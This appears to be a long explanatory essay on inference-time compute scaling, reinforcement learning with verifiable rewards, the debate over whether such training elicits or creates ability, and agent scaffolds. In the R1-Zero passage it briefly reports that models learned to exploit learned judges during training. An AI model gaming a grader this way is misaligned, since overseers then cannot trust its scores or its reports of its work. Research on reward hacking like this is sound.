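In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt. With 250 attempts, at least one worked for 56% of the bugs, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. The 56% assumes that the benchmark's tests can be used to pick out a working fix, but a programmer with a new bug does not have those tests yet.

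Repeated attempts could also save money. The DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs with five attempts at each, for $10.80 in total, while GPT-4o solved 24% with one attempt at each, for $39.

Their results on MATH, a set of competition problems, show what happens without such a check. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. To choose among the attempts, the researchers tried voting, a model that scores answers, and a combination of the two. At best, the hundredfold increase in attempts raised accuracy from 40.5% to 41.4%. A correct answer was nearly always among the attempts, but these methods often failed to pick it out. Better checkers may do so more often, because the model's correct answers usually seem to come with valid reasoning. When the researchers read 105 of its correct solutions to GSM8K problems, the reasoning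 was valid in more than 90%.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. This is likely because benchmarks mix problems of very different difficulty. With ten times as many attempts, a model can solve problems on which its chance of success per attempt is about ten times smaller. More attempts stop helping when that chance is practically zero. The Pythia models, which had seen relatively little code in training, solved no problems in one programming benchmark even with 10,000 attempts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly puts the highest returns where a model is competent but has not already solved most of the problems.

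Snell and colleagues tested whether inference compute can replace training compute. They compared a small model that could search or revise its answers with a model about 14 times larger that answered once, giving both the same total compute, including training. The more heavily people use the small model, the less extra compute it gets per question, because the compute saved in training is spread over more questions. It can use 53 times its normal inference compute on each question if it writes as many tokens in use as it read in training, but only about 16 times if it writes 22 times as many tokens.

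The small model did better on easy and medium problems, especially with light use. On hard problems or with heavy use, the larger model was usually the better use of compute, and on the hardest fifth of problems extra inference compute barely helped the small model. The small model's gains also depended on extra training. Prompting alone was not effective at getting the model to correct itself, so the researchers trained one version to revise answers and another to score them. The reviser still turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so a vote or the scorer had to choose among the versions.

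OpenAI's o1 and o3 models brought these curves to wide attention. Its chart for o1, a model with trained reasoning, showed accuracy on AIME rising from about 20% to about 80% as inference compute grew a hundredfold. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported two results for an early version of o3 on a set of puzzles that are easy for people:

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
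|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

That is about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. It argued that adding compute to GPT-4 could not have produced these scores, and the later GPT-4o had scored only 5%. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason and had trained it partly on this benchmark's public puzzles, so the result supports premise 2 only on the broad reading.

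### Budgets of millions of tokens

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) later tested much larger budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, running six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one simple scaffold. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and when the record grew too long, the scaffold replaced old parts of it with a summary.

| Test | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
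|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. That doesn't explain the small gain on HealthBench, where the budget grew more than 600-fold. On a separate set of hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving as budgets grew. This suggests better training extends the range over which extra compute helps, although the test had only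 12 problems.

In half the runs, the scaffold told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this information and 9.3 without it. Even the 9.3-point gain is generous, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any submission was right, whether or not the model could tell which one. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of the tests. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

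*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared the methods on eight open models and more than 30 billion tokens of output. No method was best everywhere, but accuracy kept rising with the computation budget when the best method was used for each budget. By contrast, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* typically shows scores on its newer, interactive puzzles levelling off as models reason for longer.

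The most impressive results come from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. OpenAI gave a model 4,000 open problems and in October 2026 released results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that the compute for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the figure to about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. Of the 372 results, 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and 14 others needed repairs.

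Binder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that in November the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge used unreleased Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. These results again combine new training with a lot of computation at answer time, so we can't tell what either would have achieved alone.

### What the curve costs

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that people misread charts of inference compute. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), which Forethought published, he points out that their horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so what looks like steady progress involves explosive growth in cost. If a score *S* rises by *b* points for every tenfold increase in compute *C*, then

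$$S=a+b\log_{10}C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C=10^{(S-a)/b}$$

With *b* equal to five points, as in the o3 results, a gain of 15 points multiplies the cost by a thousand. Brown and colleagues' repeated attempts produce a curve of the same shape, so the shape alone isn't enough to conclude that o1 does anything better than brute force, though Ord guesses that it does. He also estimated that compute costs for a given result fall about fourfold a year. At that rate, costs fall a thousandfold in about five years, and o3's most expensive score would become affordable around 2030.

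Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) applies the argument to trained reasoning. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. On hard mathematics problems, the newer model scored 6 points higher with answers of the same length, and chains up to 30 times longer added another 28 points. On three benchmarks, longer chains accounted for 63% to 92% of the gain, and that part of the gain requires extra compute on every question. This does not show that the older model could have used the extra tokens, because the newer model learned to use them in training.

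For agents, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) divides the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it. Using a METR chart, Ord estimated that o3 cost about $40 an hour at its most economical and $350 an hour at the longest tasks it could manage, compared with $120 for a human engineer. The o3 figures are probably too high, because METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from o1's, and because Ord's method uses the maximum budget for each task, while many successful runs finish far below it.

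Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) objects that a higher cost may only reflect a larger task. A model that uses ten times more compute on tasks ten times longer is no more expensive relative to a person. AI labour becomes less competitive only if its cost rises as a share of the human cost. In a comment on the post, Ord agreed that the early part of the curves deserves separate treatment, and noted that returns there are even better than the post suggested. He is concerned about the later part, where more compute adds very little.

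The main reply to Ord is that costs are falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for about the same score. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

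Some of that reduction comes from training on the outputs of computation-heavy inference. A developer can use a lot of computation to get good solutions, then train a model that needs less to produce similar ones directly. Snell and colleagues suggested doing this repeatedly, with each improved model producing better solutions for the next round. Epoch AI warns that models trained this way seem more brittle and may look better on benchmarks than in real use. The loop also needs a way to pick out good solutions, or the next model will learn from the bad ones.

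These replies are much more convincing on the broad reading. If the weights stay fixed, better chips and software can still make each token cheaper, but the model will need just as many tokens. Most of the improvement on FrontierMath came from switching to a model that needed fewer tokens.

High costs matter less if a single success is valuable enough. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* points out that logarithmic returns could make widespread use too expensive while a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem is still worth running. The mathematical results of 2026 show that some such problems can be solved for much less. But a laboratory can rely on this only if it can tell when a query has succeeded.

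### With and without a reliable check

For tasks with a reliable check, premise 2 holds even on the narrow reading, as long as the model has some chance of success and someone can afford the attempts. Formal mathematics is the clearest case. Even there, the computer confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and someone has to check that this statement matches the original question. Correct proofs can also leave people with little understanding. When OpenAI released further results later in October, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) described the manuscripts as a form of raw research data, and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

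Results in much of AI research can be checked only in part. A researcher who changes how a model is trained can measure whether the new model scores better, but trying many changes and keeping the one with the highest score favours changes that scored well by luck. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems on experimental research, therefore chooses the best of up to three runs on one set of data and reports that run's result on another. Each check also requires an experiment, which can take far more chip time than checking a proof.

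Without a reliable check, premise 2 fails on the narrow reading for the methods Brown and colleagues tested, because voting and scoring had nearly stopped improving after about a hundred attempts. Better-trained judges could raise that limit, which is a reason to expect more from the broad reading. But those experiments used school and competition mathematics, where every question has an answer that researchers can use to train and test a judge. Choosing a research direction gives a judge much less to learn from, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and people rarely pursue the alternatives far enough to compare them.

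## Training models to reason, and whether this creates new ability

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write more, but how well the model uses the extra tokens depends on its weights. Since about 2024, developers have trained models specifically to use these tokens well. One way is to have the model imitate worked solutions that people have written. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1* that good solutions take a lot of human labour to write and often leave out the checks and second thoughts that a model needs to learn. Another way, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs only questions whose answers a computer can check. The model writes its own reasoning, and training makes reasoning that ends in a right answer more likely.

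### One round of training

Suppose the question is a competition problem whose answer is 73. One round goes like this:

1. The training program samples eight complete answers from the model, each with its own reasoning.
2. A checker compares the final answers with 73. Two match and score 1, and the other six score 0.
3. The program computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the group as a whole.
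4. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the two right answers more probable and those of the six wrong answers less probable, in proportion to the advantages.

For *G* answers with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so the formula gives rare successes more weight.

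This method, group relative policy optimisation, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual method before it trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer would score. The group average does the same job for much less computation. The update then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D$$

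where $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Once a right answer has become 1 + ε times as likely, making it likelier still brings no further benefit, so a single lucky answer can't change the model very much. The last term is a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, with *D* measuring the drift and β setting the size of the penalty.

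This procedure doesn't identify which step made an answer right or wrong. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even if it is part of a harmless mistake. The model also learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score, because all the advantages are zero. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 98% of groups of 16 answers will contain no correct answer to learn from.

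### o1, R1-Zero and R1

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made trained reasoning famous. It did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on mathematics and science questions. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes this to the new training method, since o1 did not use much more training compute. OpenAI published a chart showing that o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with the compute used for this training, but it gave few details of how the training worked.

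The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied many of those details in January 2025. Its researchers created R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, without any worked solutions. The reward had two equal parts, one for a correct answer and one for keeping the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The researchers did not use a second network as the judge because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

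R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps. At each step it answered 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a vote among 16 attempts. Its answers grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. When the researchers doubled the limit on answer length to 65,536 tokens late in the run, both length and accuracy jumped. R1-Zero had learned to use extra tokens to improve its answers, which GPT-4 could do only up to a point.

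R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make the more usable R1, Guo and colleagues went back to the base model and added several stages:

| Test | R1-Zero | Readable examples | + reinforcement learning | + 800,000 examples | + more reinforcement learning (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 43.2% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 49.2% |
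| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of general answers) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The finished R1 was barely better at mathematics than R1-Zero, but people would much prefer its answers. Its gains on software were modest, and Guo and colleagues explain that they did little reinforcement learning on software because each attempt takes so long to test. They also left proofs out of the mathematics training because a program could not easily check them. R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

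### What models now practise in training

Developers have since extended the training to tools and long tasks. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of a million training attempts from a single day. The median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes and one turn (one output from the model). With tools, the median attempt took 51 minutes and 89 turns in web research, and 93 minutes and 249 turns in software engineering. When an attempt cannot be checked exactly, developers now rely heavily on other language models to grade it.

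Leading models in 2026 therefore reason and use tools without special prompting, and their training covers much of what scaffolds used to organise for them. For example, the coding company Cursor trains its Composer models in an environment that closely imitates its own product, as Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

Training may also teach a model to use more compute than it had during training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls this "compute extrapolation" and reports that some recent models do it. He adds that models learn many of the most effective ways to use inference compute, rather than having an outside program apply them.

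### The case that training only draws ability out

The training may have given these models new abilities, or it may have drawn out abilities that their pretrained weights already held. Lambert argues for the second view, known as elicitation, in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He compares a pretrained model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team gets at the start of the season. The team spends the year on aerodynamics and other systems, and often gains more that way than from a new chassis. His best evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems improves a model more than training it on millions of worked solutions.

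R1-Zero's rewards also contained very little information. Each of its 5.3 million answers was marked right or wrong, so the rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits in total, or less than 700 kilobytes. It seems unlikely that a model could learn competition mathematics from so little information unless it already knew most of it. But this argument is not conclusive, because Go programs have started from random play and learned to beat the best human players with only wins and losses as a reward.

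Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the elicitation view directly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They reasoned that if training creates ability, the trained model should solve problems that the pretrained model cannot solve even with many attempts. They therefore compared the coverage of pretrained models and their trained versions, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The models had between 7 and 32 billion weights, and most of the tests were in mathematics, with some in programming and visual reasoning.

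With one attempt, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the pretrained models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a 32-billion-weight pretrained model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it along the way:

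| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

As training went on, the model solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer when given 256 attempts. The pretrained and trained models also solved largely the same problems. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, one pretrained model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, and that the pretrained model's abilities limit what the trained model can do.

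The paper contrasts reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. A 7-billion-weight model trained on R1's reasoning had higher coverage than its pretrained version at every number of attempts. A model of that size can therefore gain more ability than reinforcement learning had given it.

### How far that result reaches

Lucky guesses could inflate the pretrained models' coverage, since they get hundreds of chances to hit on the right number. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems, and found at least one valid solution to nearly every problem. Their standard may have been generous. One solution they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the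 final answer is right. The pretrained models also overtook the trained ones in programming, and luck can't explain that result because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

The loss of coverage in the table may come partly from repetition. At 128 problems a step, the model went through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times in 450 steps, whereas R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times. Between steps 300 and 450, the first-attempt score rose by 9 points on the training problems but by only 1 on new ones, which suggests that the model was memorising. Repetition in this run does not explain the whole effect, because Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover in models that other groups had trained.

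Later work on small models mostly supports the elicitation view for easy mathematics, but does not always find a loss of coverage. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a one-billion-weight model through 13 stages of training on GSM8K. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage at 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts. The paper attributed much of the gain from short training to better formatting, but found that longer training modestly improves reasoning itself.

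*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) found that a model's weights move largely along a single direction during training. Extrapolating along that direction from the early steps matched the performance of a fully trained model without the rest of the training. We would expect this if training mostly brings out ability the model already has.

ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, is the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues. It trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps, over four times as many as in the table above, and on a wider range of tasks that covered mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. Because the starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning, ProRL shows that reinforcement learning can add to the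 abilities of a model that already reasons, but doesn't show that it can create reasoning in a model that has none.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect better-designed training to achieve more. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, it will complete the whole task once in ten billion attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning will have practically no successes to reinforce. If the model first practises on two-step pieces, it succeeds once in a hundred attempts and can learn from that, then combine the pieces it has mastered into longer ones. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) proves that, with a suitable sequence of tasks, the starting model needs some chance of success only on short blocks, which is an exponentially weaker requirement than some chance of success on the whole task.

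*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, some models learned basic skills from examples and then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. Another study found that models can learn to solve problems they never solved at first, provided the reward gives credit for partial progress. The paper also cites Wu and colleagues, who argue that models still can't discover entirely original solutions through reinforcement learning.

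The elicitation view is well supported for short training on problems like those the pretrained model already solves occasionally. It is much less well supported for long training on a sequence of harder tasks. Each stage may draw out only what the previous stage made possible, yet the final model may do things the original model never would. None of these experiments used a model close in size to today's leading ones, or tasks with hundreds of turns.

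The distinction between eliciting an ability and creating one also matters less than it seems for long tasks. Suppose training raises a model's chance of getting each step right from 10% to 60%. Yue and colleagues would call that elicitation, but the chance of getting ten steps in a row right rises from one in ten billion to about one in 165. Unless something can check the work after each step, repeated attempts can't practically make up the difference.

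### What follows for the two readings

Even if training only brings out ability already in the fixed model, the narrow reading still depends on finding a way to do that without training. On new problems, Yue and colleagues' pretrained model solved 10% on the first attempt and 69% within 256 attempts. A scaffold can achieve the higher score only if it has a reliable checker to pick out the right answer. Training raised the first-attempt score to 28%, and the trained model needed no checker when used. Better prompts might have closed some of the gap between the pretrained and trained models, because Yue and colleagues deliberately gave the pretrained models no worked examples, but nobody has shown that prompts alone can turn a model like GPT-4o into one like o3.

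Much of the recent progress may have come from such training. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of gains in the company's main models came from what it did after pretraining. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many benchmarks, became about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and the blogger nostalgebraist suspects that the same kind of training reached full scale there later. The timing alone isn't enough to show this, because AI tools were also speeding up research by then.

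This evidence weakens the narrow reading as an account of progress since 2024, because the biggest gains required new weights. It supports the broad reading, regardless of who is right about elicitation. If the pretrained model does set the limit, developers can raise it by pretraining a better model. Cursor found that more pretraining on code made its later reinforcement learning work better. In *Composer 2.5*, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute.

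### How much compute this training uses

The first reasoning models needed surprisingly little compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations and cost around $1 million. That is about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, and it is probably too high. The estimate assumes that the model wrote about 2 trillion tokens, but under DeepSeek's published settings, R1-Zero could have written at most 0.21 trillion. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning therefore used no more than about 2% of the pretraining compute, though R1 itself took further training.

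Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates very roughly that the new techniques for training models to reason let developers match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. This helps explain why GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 even though OpenAI probably used less compute to train it.

Because reasoning training started small, it could also grow very fast. OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as to train o1, which came out four months earlier. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that growth at this rate could last only about another year, because reasoning training would by then use a large share of all training compute and could grow no faster than the total.

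That seems to have happened. SemiAnalysis estimates that Lambert reproduces show pretraining falling from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute between early 2024 and late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining rose from 5% to 55%. Even if the companies devoted all their compute to training after pretraining, its share could not quite double again. Growth beyond that has to come from more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*, OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months instead of four.

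Whether progress slows as a result depends on how much each increase improves the model. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to calculate that it typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. He expects most further gains from this approach to come from longer reasoning. Cursor's experience is more encouraging. *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a model with 20 times more reinforcement learning than the previous version, on the same pretrained model. By that point this stage had used more compute than pretraining, and performance on the company's own coding problems was still climbing, especially on the hard ones. Ord's ratio also reflects the methods OpenAI used in 2024 and 2025, and better methods could improve it. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for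 LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on what they call the first large systematic study of the question.

Longer tasks make learning even less efficient. When the only feedback is success or failure, an attempt yields at most one bit of information, whether it took a thousand tokens or a million. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reinforcement learning on the hardest tasks a model can do provides roughly a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining. Credit for partial progress helps, but someone has to work out what counts as progress. Developers also need many problems that are hard enough to teach the model something but can still be graded. Such problems are much easier to find in programming than in research projects that take months.

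## What a scaffold does, step by step

Even a model trained to use tools needs a scaffold to run its commands and decide when to stop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's success depends on how its model and harness work together.

### One loop and one training script

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a scaffold small enough to describe almost completely. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) asks an agent to improve the script that trains a small language model. Three files matter:

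- `train.py` contains the small model and its training procedure. The agent may change anything in it.
- `prepare.py` contains the data and the test. The agent may not touch it.
- `program.md` contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes.

Each experiment trains the small model for five minutes on one chip and produces one number, the loss on text held back from training. A lower loss means the model predicts text better. The agent keeps a change if the loss falls and undoes it otherwise. It can run about 100 experiments overnight.

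The loop is much the same as in the earlier bug-fixing example. In pseudocode:

```
history = instructions + descriptions of the tools
repeat until the budget runs out:
    action = model(history)
    if action is "finish": stop
    result = run(action)
    history = history + action + result
```

On this task, a run might begin like this:

1. The model outputs a command to read `train.py`. The scaffold adds the file's contents to the history.
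2. The model outputs a command to run the script unchanged. Five minutes later, the scaffold adds the loss, 0.991.
3. The model writes that a deeper network might learn more in the same time, and outputs an edit that raises the number of layers from 8 to 12.
4. The script crashes because the chip has run out of memory. The scaffold adds the error message.
5. The model outputs an edit that halves the batch of text the chip processes at once. The loss is now 0.988, so the change stays.

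The model keeps no memory between calls, so when it chooses the edit in step 5, its only information about the crash is the error message in the history.

A working scaffold needs little more than this. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, most of them for programming. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code. It consists of a loop, a command line as its only tool, a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although the scores come from different models and dates. Much of the code in the larger systems deals with safety, recovery from failures and cost.

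### Tools and the design of their interface

With chain-of-thought prompting alone, a model has only the information in its weights and prompt, so it can't look up a fact or test whether an idea works. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by putting written reasoning and tool use into the same loop. If *A* is the set of actions that affect the outside world, such as a search, and *L* is the set of all possible texts, the model chooses each output from *A* ∪ *L*. An output from *L*, called a thought, doesn't affect the outside world, but the scaffold adds it to the history, where it can guide the next action.

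The ReAct paper tested PaLM on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Chain-of-thought prompting alone answered 29.4% correctly, searching without thoughts 25.7%, and ReAct, which combines the two, 27.4%. Adding search to chain-of-thought prompting didn't raise the score, but it changed the kinds of mistakes. In a sample of wrong answers, invented facts caused 56% of the failures with chain-of-thought prompting and none with ReAct. ReAct made more reasoning errors and often got stuck repeating the same thought and action. The best result, 35.1%, came from running ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, taking a vote among several chains of thought.

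ReAct did much better on ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, where it beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points with only one or two worked examples in the prompt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes that success to how closely the examples resembled the test tasks. Even replacing words with synonyms hurt performance, and mixing thoughts with actions wasn't what helped. If that is right, the model was copying a pattern from the prompt more than it was planning.

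Training made the loop more useful. On HotpotQA, prompting smaller PaLM models to use ReAct gave the worst results of the four methods that Yao and colleagues compared. After the models were trained on 3,000 successful examples, ReAct gave the best results, and a trained model with 8 billion weights beat every prompted model with 62 billion. So in 2022 the broad reading of the sufficiency claim already had some support on a task where the narrow reading had little.

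The way a tool presents its results also matters. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, noticed that a normal command line suits people better than models. It has commands with dozens of options, prints pages of irrelevant matches, and gives no warning when an edit breaks a file. They designed simpler commands for searching, viewing and editing, and kept the model, GPT-4 Turbo, the same. With an ordinary command line it fixed 11.0% of 300 software bugs. With the new interface it fixed 18.0%. They also changed one part of the interface at a time:

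| Change to the interface | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No special command for editing | 10.3% |
| Search results shown one by one instead of in a short list | 12.0% |
| No special command for searching | 15.7% |
| Whole files shown instead of 100 lines at a time | 12.7% |
| All earlier results kept in full instead of the last five | 15.0% |

The smaller differences could be luck, since three percentage points is only nine bugs. The agent did worse with a badly designed search tool than with none, because it looked through every match until it had used up its budget or its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The edit command ran a syntax checker and rejected any edit that introduced certain errors, so the model could try again before building on a broken file.

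This is good evidence for premise 1 on the narrow reading, at least for programming in 2024. Mini-SWE-agent's scores suggest that newer models need less help of this kind, but testing this would require comparing scaffolds on the same model.

### Why long tasks fail

Small error rates compound over a long task, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi, but a scaffold can repair some errors before they do harm. Suppose a task takes *N* steps, the agent makes an error on a fraction *e* of them, and checks catch and repair a fraction *r* of the errors. If any unrepaired error ruins the task, and errors are independent of each other, then

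$$P(\text{success})=\big(1-e(1-r)\big)^N$$

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 200-step task about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). If checks repair half of the errors, success rises to 37%. If they repair nine in ten, only one step in a thousand still fails, and success rises to about 82% (0.999²⁰⁰). A model that makes a tenth as many errors could achieve the same improvement without checks.

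The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose one run in ten starts from a misunderstanding and gets 10% of its steps wrong, while the other nine make no errors. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but about 90% of runs succeed. The repair figure is also uncertain, because a model that checks its own work may miss the errors that come from its own misunderstanding.

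Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of independent errors to METR's tasks. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life:

$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}},\qquad T_p=T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

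Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and $T_p$ is the length at which the agent succeeds with probability *p*. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance for two days' work. An agent with a 50% time horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about three hours, a 99% horizon of under nine minutes and a 99.9% horizon of under a minute. Ord found that the curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter.

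Some of the evidence went against a constant rate from the start. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas Ord's formula gives a factor of about three. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind after a reanalysis that let the failure rate vary:

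$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

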